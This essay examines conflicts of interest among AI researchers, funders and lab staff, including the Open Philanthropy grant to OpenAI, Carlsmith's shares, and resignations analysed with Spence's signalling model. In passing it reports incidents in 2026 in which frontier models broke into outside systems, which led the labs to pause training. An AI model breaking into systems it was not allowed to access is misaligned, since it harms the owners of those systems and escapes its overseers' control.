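Equity creates the plainest conflict. If a lab delays a product for safety reasons and the lab's value drops, every employee with shares loses money, and the leaders who make the decision usually lose most. A salary stays the same when a product is late but stops when the employee leaves, so it mainly discourages people from annoying whoever can dismiss them. A grant is like a salary that expires, and the researcher who wants it renewed has a reason to please the funder. A technology company may prefer reassuring results, while a foundation worried about catastrophe may prefer results that show there is more to worry about.

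Access to models matters most to outside researchers. Those who need a lab's permission to study an unreleased system could lose a whole line of work by offending the lab, even if it has never paid them. Family ties and friendships are common in a small field whose members often live, work and socialise together. Status can also bind people to a position, because a researcher famous for predicting disaster, or for mocking such predictions, would find it embarrassing to switch sides.

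Attachment to a cause, such as preventing human extinction or speeding up the cures that AI might bring, can sway someone's judgment as much as money can, but it is much less clear that it counts as a conflict of interest.

### Whether non-financial interests belong

Thompson and the National Academies include recognition and favours to friends among secondary interests. They say rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate fairly, and that it isn't necessarily more corrupting than other secondary interests. The US Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook* says non-financial conflicts permeate academic research culture.

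Some people inside the labs agree that money may be the smaller influence. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was moving from a large philanthropic funder to a frontier lab, and readers asked about the shares he would receive. An Anthropic employee replied that equity was a tiny part of the pressures on their own judgement, which also included their social environment, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had every reason to doubt the claim. The exchange illustrates why Thompson did not want to rely on self-examination.

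The case against a broad definition is that it would cover everybody, since every researcher wants recognition and has opinions. If these count as conflicts, someone with a million dollars in shares can answer criticism by saying that the critic is conflicted too, and the term no longer distinguishes anyone. Researchers also can't sell their convictions or put them in a trust, as they can with shares. And a broad definition can exclude useful people. Harvard's Ash Center reports an example from Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung, in which a rule barred an education economist from working on US student loan policy because she had student loans, like tens of millions of other Americans.

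Commitment to a cause is also hard to classify as a conflict of interest, because the cause may be the primary interest. A safety charity exists to prevent catastrophe, so an employee who cares deeply about preventing it has no competing interest. The employee may still be biased and may overrate weak evidence of danger, but this bias is not a conflict of interest.

The most workable test for a conflict of interest is what a person would lose by reaching a different conclusion. A marriage, friendship, job or board seat counts because it can be named and checked, and because the person could lose it or see it suffer. A belief alone does not count, but if someone's career and standing come to depend on it, the career and standing are secondary interests, whatever the belief is.

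### What sponsorship does to medical research

Under Thompson's definition, people must have grounds from experience for thinking that a situation tends to distort judgement. The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined papers comparing company-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

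The review rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. It could conclude little about harms, because only four papers had usable figures and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Looking only for sloppy work would therefore not have revealed the problem.

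*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that, across its whole dataset, a psychiatric drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. To rule out the possibility that companies pay for trials of better drugs, the paper compared trials that tested the same combination of drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Effexor's maker alone had funded, and in one of the other three.

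Most of the gap arose because trials with results favorable to the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other practices changed around the same time. So selective publication can create a large distortion even when each published trial reports its own numbers correctly.

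*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, shows that sponsorship does not always inflate a study's results. Yet the written conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies, compared with 21 of the 28 others. Those samples are small, but Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored work. This is a reason to look at the results of AI research before the summary.

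### Technology companies and the people who study them

Nobody has run Oostrom's comparison on AI research. The existing evidence mostly shows how common ties to industry are. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and recorded whether any of fourteen large technology companies, including OpenAI, had ever funded or employed them. They did this before ChatGPT existed, so their counts are out of date.

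| Professors with known funding | Direct company funding | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The last figure, which became well known, leaves out 16 ethics authors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine. If they are included, the confirmed share is 65%. A single internship years earlier was enough to count as a tie. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely than other AI professors to have direct company funding, so the companies may have been paying for AI research in general. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether the ties changed anyone's conclusions. They could hardly have done so with this group, because only one professor in it was known to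 have no tie.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, described how companies could shift the scientific record without anyone committing fraud. Companies can, for instance, keep unfavorable internal findings private or publish only the safety measures that worked. They can also pay independent scientists whose views already suit them, without interfering in their work, which the paper calls industrial selection. Even if every scientist involved is honest and uninfluenced by the money, the field still shifts toward the companies' views because the scientists they fund can afford to do more research than others.

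Companies can also influence which results count as significant through their choice of statistical rules. When Meta's researchers measured whether the company's platform improved well-being, they accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1 (roughly, results that chance alone would produce less than a tenth of the time). Collaborations on the 2020 US election used stricter rules. One of them estimated that leaving the platform cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a *p*-value of 0.015, but correcting for the number of tests raised that value to 0.076, and the result no longer counted as significant. It would have counted under the rule used for well-being. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and a reader would notice the problem only by comparing the two studies.

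A follow-up, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About 49% had at least one author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journal's rules would cover, and fewer than half of those articles disclosed the tie. Only 21% of individual authors had such ties. Most of these ties belonged to a small group with long relationships with the companies, who also tended to publish most often.

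Researchers with ties to the companies were also unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave. Companies could have produced this pattern by steering attention towards users and away from their products, but it could also have arisen without any plan if researchers who liked experiments on sharing headlines happened to find the companies useful partners. The team said it could not prove that the companies had steered attention.

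### Where the comparison breaks down

Abdalla and Abdalla modelled their paper on the history of tobacco. Cigarette makers set up a research council whose lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and they paid for work on other possible causes of lung cancer, including pet birds. The public knows this because lawsuits forced the companies to release their files. No such files exist for technology companies, so the pair did not claim that the companies intend to distort research. They also acknowledged that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than a death from smoking. They said they kept the analogy partly for the gut reaction it provokes, which may wake up a complacent reader but isn't evidence.

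Medicine is the fairer comparison, though still an imperfect one. A forecast about superhuman AI depends far more on judgement than a drug trial does, because it has no agreed outcome or rival treatment to measure against, and on Thompson's account more discretion means more room for influence. It is also harder to tell which way a financial interest biases a lab's claims. A drug company wants its drug to work, but a lab may want the public to think its models are safe, or may gain from talk of their frightening power. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay remarked that many people already assume warnings of extinction are a sales technique. A reader who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't correct for it by simply lowering an estimate.

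Industry ties also give researchers data and access they need. Only the companies can run experiments across a whole platform or look inside an unreleased model, and Abdalla and Abdalla accepted that critical work is nearly impossible without the companies' cooperation. In the 2026 study, papers with industry ties had about twice the impact of other papers, on measures that included citations and mentions in policy documents. Better data may be part of the reason. Thompson acknowledges this kind of benefit with the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a new treatment and may be the only person able to design a valid trial of it. Excluding that scientist would protect the trial from bias but also ruin it. But this argument supports giving such people access and a limited role under independent oversight. It doesn't justify giving them special authority over the final verdict, and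 it doesn't apply to commentators whose ties bring no data or skill.

### A grant between housemates

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) said that the grant bought no equity and that its main benefit would be influence over how a leading lab approached safety.

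Near the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Earlier on the page, it had named OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs that best met its criteria, a view based "in large part" on what its technical advisers thought.

This was a conflict of interest under any reading of Thompson that includes family and friends. The primary interest was the best use of charitable money. Karnofsky's secondary interest was the welfare of people he lived with and was about to be related to, and the two advisers had a direct interest in their employer's finances. The ties were close and continuing, the sum was large, and decisions like this are almost entirely discretionary. Open Philanthropy wrote that fully explaining the grant's size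 would be prohibitively difficult.

Open Philanthropy had some checks in place, consulting other AI labs and safety organisations and planning yearly reviews. Its central bet was that OpenAI would probably become extraordinarily important if powerful AI arrived early, and that bet looks good in hindsight. But OpenAI's importance does not settle whether a board seat was worth $30 million, or whether a committee of strangers would have paid that much.

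Awkwardly, the friendships were also an argument for the grant. Open Philanthropy listed existing informal relationships with OpenAI's staff among the things that would help the two organisations talk productively. That may well have been true, and a stranger on the board might have learned less. In a field this small, the people with the best access often have the most serious conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy could still have kept the friendships and given the decision to someone who didn't share a house with OpenAI's employees.

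### Karnofsky changes desks

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who became president of Anthropic, and he has said publicly that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In April 2024 he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) that he no longer did much grant-making and that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less confusion about his role, especially given his marriage. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being.

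The move reduced one conflict of interest but left another. At Carnegie he planned to work on early warning signs of dangerous AI and on commitments to pause if protections fell short. Such commitments would bind Anthropic, among other companies, so readers of that work had as much reason to know about his marriage as grant applicants did.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models, and that he answered to the chief science officer. The company had not announced the hire, though Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile.

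This is the least confusing of his three positions, because everybody expects an employee to have an interest in the employer. It is also the most serious, because the policy exists partly to stop the company from doing profitable things that are too dangerous, and his household gains when the company does well. He also had years of relevant experience, so his reputation closely matched the job. None of this shows that he wrote a weaker rule than he otherwise would have. But outsiders would need some independent check before relying on the policy, and reporting to another executive with a stake in the company does not provide one.

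### Donors with shares and writers with subscribers

A nonprofit can have a conflict of interest even if none of its staff own shares in an AI lab. Suppose it publishes criticism of frontier labs and gets most of its budget from people whose wealth is in one of them. The staff's secondary interest is their salaries, which depend on donors who might dislike a damaging report or have less to give if it lowered the lab's value.

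This arrangement is likely to become more common. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee described a company scheme that matched donations of equity. For relatively early staff, it matched three to one on up to half of their shares. Another employee had made a binding pledge to give half to charity. Giving shares away removes the donor's personal interest in them, but a charity that expects the shares, or still holds them, has a reason to hope the price stays up.

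How serious the conflict is depends mostly on how easily the group could replace the donor. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that an organisation may become dependent on a funder who provides too much of its money, and that it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget because it did not consider that share too large. A group with ten unrelated donors can afford to lose one. It would also help if donors promised money for several years and had no say over topics. The donors may sincerely want the criticism, but their motives do not remove the conflict.

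A writer who argues that AI is overhyped may live on subscriptions from readers who agree. The income may be tiny next to a lab employee's shares, but Thompson measures an interest against ordinary income in the profession, and subscriptions could be all the writer earns. The relationship is continuing, the writer has complete discretion, and only the subscribers review the work. If new evidence suggested that AI was advancing quickly, reporting it fairly might cost the writer money. A writer who warns about AI to subscribers who already fear it is in the same position when the evidence is reassuring.

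This conflict is milder than it looks, for two reasons. First, Thompson's definition concerns professional judgement that others rely on, and a reader who subscribes for entertainment or argument relies on the writer less than a legislator does who asks the same person for expert testimony. Second, the readers probably came because the writer was already sceptical. This is industrial selection with subscribers in the role of the company. Their money determines which writers can afford to keep writing, and need not have changed what any of them thinks. Readers who want to know whether AI is overhyped should still be careful about treating the number of popular sceptics, or popular pessimists, as evidence.

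### Carlsmith and the shares

Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and eventually led a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. He then went to Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. He thought his background in philosophy suited the job, and he wanted to see firsthand a process he had been writing about as an outsider.

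His essay concedes an unusual amount. He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and said that Anthropic might play a part in it. He believed the company did more good than harm in expectation, but was less sure than he would have liked. He expected a new social circle to affect his views, and thought it lucky that he had already published many of them. Readers can compare these with what he writes later, though he could also change his mind because he learned something. He also negotiated the right to publish without approval on anything except his work at the company.

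Carlsmith planned to live so that he could afford to quit or to see his shares lose their value. A reader asked why he would take the shares at all, since someone judging whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune by saying no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it. His reasons for taking them were the good that donations could do, but also security, freedom to fund his own projects, and help for his family. He would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

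He has a serious conflict by Thompson's standard, because the sum is large, the relationship continues, and deciding how an AI system should behave is almost entirely a matter of judgement. His candour does not change that, but it gives readers a fairly exact account of the interests involved from the person best placed to know them, and he acknowledges that some risk of distortion remains.

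## Resignations and refused equity as proof of sincerity

An opportunist could easily imitate candour like Carlsmith's, but refusing the shares would have been harder to imitate. That is why many people see giving up a fortune to warn about AI as proof of sincerity. Economists have a theory of when that conclusion is sound.

### Spence's model

The American economist Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), work for which he later shared a Nobel prize. He imagined employers who can't tell able applicants from less able ones. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this model, but able people find it easier, so an amount *y* costs them *y*/2 and costs everyone else *y*.

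Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *r* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who studies ends up with 2 − *r*, which is less than 1 if *r* is more than 1. An able worker who studies ends up with 2 − *r*/2, which is more than 1 if *r* is less than 2. So if employers ask for 1.5 units, only able workers study, and employers are right to pay them more even though they learned nothing useful.

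A sacrifice can reveal sincerity in the same way, provided that an insincere person would not make it. Suppose an employee of a frontier lab forfeits $2 million in shares by resigning in protest, and the resulting fame would be worth $0.5 million to an opportunist. An opportunist would lose $1.5 million overall and so keeps the job. A sincere person resigns if speaking freely is worth more than $1.5 million to them. Only sincere people resign, so the audience can safely infer that anyone who resigns means it. But if the fame is worth $5 million, an opportunist gains $3 million by resigning, and forfeiting the same $2 million no longer distinguishes sincere people from opportunists.

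Fame is also worth less when the audience is suspicious. Suppose it is worth $5 million to someone whom everybody believes, and proportionally less as belief falls, while resigning costs $2 million. Of 100 employees, 20 are sincere and would all resign. If the 80 opportunists resigned too, the audience would put the chance of sincerity at 20%, fame would be worth only $1 million, and the opportunists would regret leaving. If none of them resigned, fame would be worth the full $5 million and they would regret staying. When 30 opportunists resign, 20 of the 50 people who leave are sincere, so belief is 40%, fame is worth the $2 million it cost, and no opportunist would gain by switching. Resigning then doubles the audience's confidence that someone is sincere, but a person who resigns is still more likely than not to be an opportunist.

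Outsiders can't observe these values, and $2 million means much more to someone with few other assets. Still, the model shows what to look for: what the person expected to lose, what they could have expected to gain, and whether they had an easier way to get the same gain.

### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly once AI approached human ability. In its exit papers, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and never to mention that promise. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the share-like units they had already earned.

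Kokotajlo refused. He put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth, and The New York Times valued it at roughly $1.7 million. Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox that May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI also released most former employees from the promise. As a result, Kokotajlo did not lose the equity he had been prepared to give up.

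His refusal was still a strong signal, because its strength depends on what he expected at the time. He may have suspected that OpenAI would back down. If he thought the odds of that were even, his expected loss was about $0.85 million, still a frightening bet for a family with few other assets. He also had little reason to expect fame. The terms were secret, so hardly anyone outside the company knew there was anything to refuse, and he could have had the money by signing and keeping quiet.

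Kokotajlo kept his equity, so he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. He later criticised the company against that interest, so the equity gives readers no reason to discount his criticism.

His complaint about the exit papers had an advantage over his wider warning, which was that other people could check it. Piper could read the documents, and OpenAI changed its policy. His doubts about how OpenAI would handle much more powerful AI were a prediction, and risking $1.7 million could not make that prediction any more accurate. (He later founded the AI Futures Project, an influential forecasting group.)

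### Hinton's retirement

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023. He said on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

Hinton's resignation from Google was a modest financial sacrifice. He was 75 and had worked there for about ten years, since it paid $44 million for a small company he had founded with two of his students. He gave his age as one reason for retiring, and many wealthy people retire at that age for ordinary reasons.

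Leaving did make Hinton more independent. After May 2023, listeners no longer had to wonder whether he was protecting his employer. A resignation can make someone more believable by ending a conflict of interest, even if the person loses nothing by leaving.

Hinton's willingness to speak against his own achievements is better evidence of his sincerity. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he no longer believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Calling an invention dangerous can also make its inventor sound important, but Hinton was already one of the most honoured computer scientists alive, and he could have enjoyed that without telling reporters he might have done harm.

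### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and, later, to hire outside auditors. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. Opponents of the bill pointed out that a law requiring audits could bring the company business.

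In July 2024 Hendrycks announced that he was divesting his stake. He explicitly presented this as a signal and challenged the venture capitalists fighting the bill to do the same. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Divestment ended the conflict that the critics had identified, which disclosure could not have done. It is less clear as proof of sincerity. Gray Swan had only just launched, so its shares might have ended up worth a fortune or nothing. Hendrycks also divested after the criticism, when his stake was giving opponents an easy argument against a bill he had spent months promoting. Someone who cared mainly about political influence might have given up the shares as readily as someone who cared mainly about safety. His decision is good evidence that he was not backing the bill for the sake of Gray Swan's profits, which was the fairly narrow point in dispute.

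His challenge to the investors was fair in principle, since the same standard should apply to both sides. A venture capitalist who sold every AI holding and still opposed the bill would have been more persuasive. But keeping an investment can also be a signal, because investors lose their own money if their forecast is wrong. It shows that they believe in the company's prospects, but reveals much less about whether they would oppose a law that didn't affect their returns.

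### Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful.

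Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he had been there for four months, and staff had to stay for six. Critics put his time there at six weeks. He gave up the chance to earn shares, although the headline suggests that he handed back shares he owned. That was still a real cost, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that Nolan said could approach $2 trillion.

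The timing is some evidence of sincerity, because an opportunist could have waited until November, collected the first shares and then posted the same warning. Coxon also kept his equity in OpenAI, which he had just accused of irresponsibility, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary. A ban would presumably have lowered the value of those shares.

Fame might have made up for the loss, so it matters how much fame Coxon could have expected. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Going by those two examples, Coxon could have hoped for a few million views but could hardly have planned on 169 million. He did plan for some publicity.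 Sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before he posted, which suggests an agreed release time. But this isn't evidence of insincerity, because a sincere person with a warning wants an audience at least as much as an opportunist does.

Coxon's first-hand evidence was more limited than the reaction suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, for example by skipping steps in overseeing its models. People without inside knowledge can assess that argument about incentives, and his sacrifice adds little support for it.

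Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Some Anthropic staff were less guarded. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was right, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

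Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but they differed over the remedy, since his essay ruled out a halt to training. By Spence's test, a chief executive's call for a general slowdown is weak evidence until the company gives something up. Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken some steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models broke into outside systems. Pausing meant giving up more than publishing an essay did, but Nolan reported that both companies were also said to be working on more powerful models.

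### Robinson leaves OpenAI

A few weeks later, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years there. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's culture was broken.

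Robinson criticised OpenAI's attitude and also its practice of iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. His essay appeared soon after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but TechCrunch reported no connection, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of its coverage, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

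Robinson's job is a better reason to listen to him than anything he may have lost by leaving it. The person in charge of a company's safety reports sees how much time the company allows for them and what happens when their findings are inconvenient. He was also criticising a system he had helped to run, which could reflect badly on him. OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict him, because a company's safeguards can improve steadily and still fall further behind what its models can do. To settle the disagreement, outsiders would need to know how often the reports delayed or changed a launch.

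### The case for staying

On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter asking people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be worse.

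Bengio wrote that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe he could keep doing the work he loved. Someone who sincerely holds such a convenient belief would see no reason to sacrifice anything, and so would fail Spence's test without lying.

He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. Paddo argued, for example, that news of Coxon's resignation spread so widely because people still working at the labs confirmed what Coxon said. That is plausible, although the summer's break-ins had already alarmed the public. Hubinger could describe the state of Anthropic's plans because he was still working on them. If he had left a year earlier, his knowledge of the company would have been out of date by the time reporters asked him about it.

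The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and would also have complained most effectively. If every worried researcher followed Bengio's advice, the remaining staff would be less worried on average, and they would still be training the models. How bad that would be depends on how much difference the worried researchers had been making. A researcher who can delay a launch gives up far more influence by leaving than one who writes reports that nobody acts on, and Robinson might say that he had been closer to the second position.

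Anyone with unvested shares also gains financially by staying, which is a reason to check their argument for it. But many sincere people think they can do more good inside, and others have children and mortgages. Spence's model lets an audience learn something from a sacrifice, but when sincere people have good reasons not to make one, the audience learns little from its absence.

Bengio openly stated his own interest. He was recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero has no shareholders, but it needs skilled people, many of whom work at the labs. Readers have reason to examine his claim that safety staff would do more good elsewhere, especially since he named LawZero as one of the alternatives.

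### Sincere people can be wrong

When someone gives up money to resign, that is evidence that they believe what they say. It is also slight evidence that the belief is true, because employees know things that outsiders don't. But the people who resign are not a random sample of employees. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees whose estimates of the danger vary widely, and only the most alarmed 1% resign in protest. The public hears from 20 sincere people but learns very little about what the other 1,980 think, because there would be a most alarmed 1% even if the typical employee thought the danger was tiny.

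Broader evidence of opinion helps with this problem. Nolan cites a letter from July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to slow the automated development of AI. She also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Many others therefore shared Coxon's concern, though perhaps not his certainty. These are still opinions, and people inside one industry can share a mistake.

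The same caution applies to sceptics. If an engineer turned down a well-paid safety job because the risks seemed imaginary, that would be good evidence of sincerity, but the risks might still be real.

### What a resignation can buy

A public resignation creates a reputation that the person can later use to get a book contract, start a nonprofit, join a rival or enter government. Leike left OpenAI complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic less than a month later. His research would very probably have got him the job without the complaint, so the move is poor evidence that he resigned to advance himself. It does show that someone can leave one lab and still earn an industry salary.

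Sincere people receive these rewards too, and often need them to continue the work they resigned to do. Someone who starts a nonprofit after leaving a lab may be acting on the same belief that made them leave. An audience can't infer a person's motive from their later success, because Spence's model depends on the reward the person could foresee.

But the rewards are becoming easier to foresee. After Coxon, anyone considering a public resignation knows that it might reach more than 100 million people. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed, helped by the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. After Bengio's letter, people considering resignation also know that a well-funded employer is waiting. This makes leaving easier for sincere people with families to support, which is what Bengio wanted, but it also makes leaving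 weaker evidence of sincerity. By the end of 2026, a resignation had to involve a greater sacrifice to be as convincing as Kokotajlo's refusal was in 2024.

Resigning also changes a person's incentives, because their reputation can come to depend on the warning they resigned over. The sacrifice is evidence of what they believed when they left, but it becomes weaker evidence of their sincerity as their new career grows. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon plans to leave the industry altogether, which would lessen this problem in his case.

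## From published forecast to investment fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner also gave up equity when OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published a 165-page essay forecasting where AI was heading and announced a fund that would invest other people's money based on the same forecast. The fund grew to tens of billions of dollars in two years, then lost two-thirds of its value in a month.

### From Columbia to OpenAI

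Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, started at Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19. He was already well known in some circles before he worked in AI, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*. The economist Tyler Cowen gave him a grant when he was 17 and called him an economics prodigy. He co-founded Columbia's effective altruism group, and that network led him to the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, which fell apart with FTX in November 2022. (There is no evidence that the charity's staff knew the money was stolen.)

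In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist also at OpenAI, was impressed when Aschenbrenner took up a neglected plan to watermark ChatGPT's text. Other colleagues found him abrasive.

### Two accounts of a dismissal

OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. He gave his own account two months later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. The leak, he said, was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, as colleagues often did. He had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at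 most kinds of mental work.)

He believed that a memo he wrote in 2023 had done him more harm. In it he argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to keep out foreign spies, and after a serious security incident he sent it to some of the board. OpenAI gave him an official warning for that. By his account, the company later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of just warning him again. An OpenAI spokesperson said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his claims.

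Both sides agree that he sent a document to outsiders. They disagree about whether this broke the rules as staff understood them, and about whether the memo mattered. The only public evidence on either point is their own accounts.

Aschenbrenner also told Patel that he had turned down close to $1 million in equity because he would have had to sign a restrictive exit agreement. That was a sacrifice for a 22-year-old with little saved, but how much it shows about his sincerity depends on what he expected to do next. Some former colleagues suspected that he had been preparing the fund while still at OpenAI, because it appeared so quickly. That is speculation, but if he already had backers in mind, $1 million was small compared with what a successful fund could earn him.

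### The essay

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* makes its forecast by extending trends. Its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, begins with OpenAI's language models, which in four years went from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were producing a similar gain. Combined, these made a tenfold improvement each year, or 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner also counted gains from what he called unhobbling, or turning a chatbot into an agent that can work alone. If these trends continued, he expected another jump of the same size by 2027, and he called AGI by that date "strikingly plausible".

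Later chapters cover the race between the United States and China. In his summary for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

An AI governance expert told Goldman that the essay repackaged what was already common wisdom inside the frontier labs. That probably made it more credible, because insiders could vouch for it. Technology investors and national security officials passed it around, and Aaronson thought it would finally persuade some general to act.

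### What readers could learn about the fund

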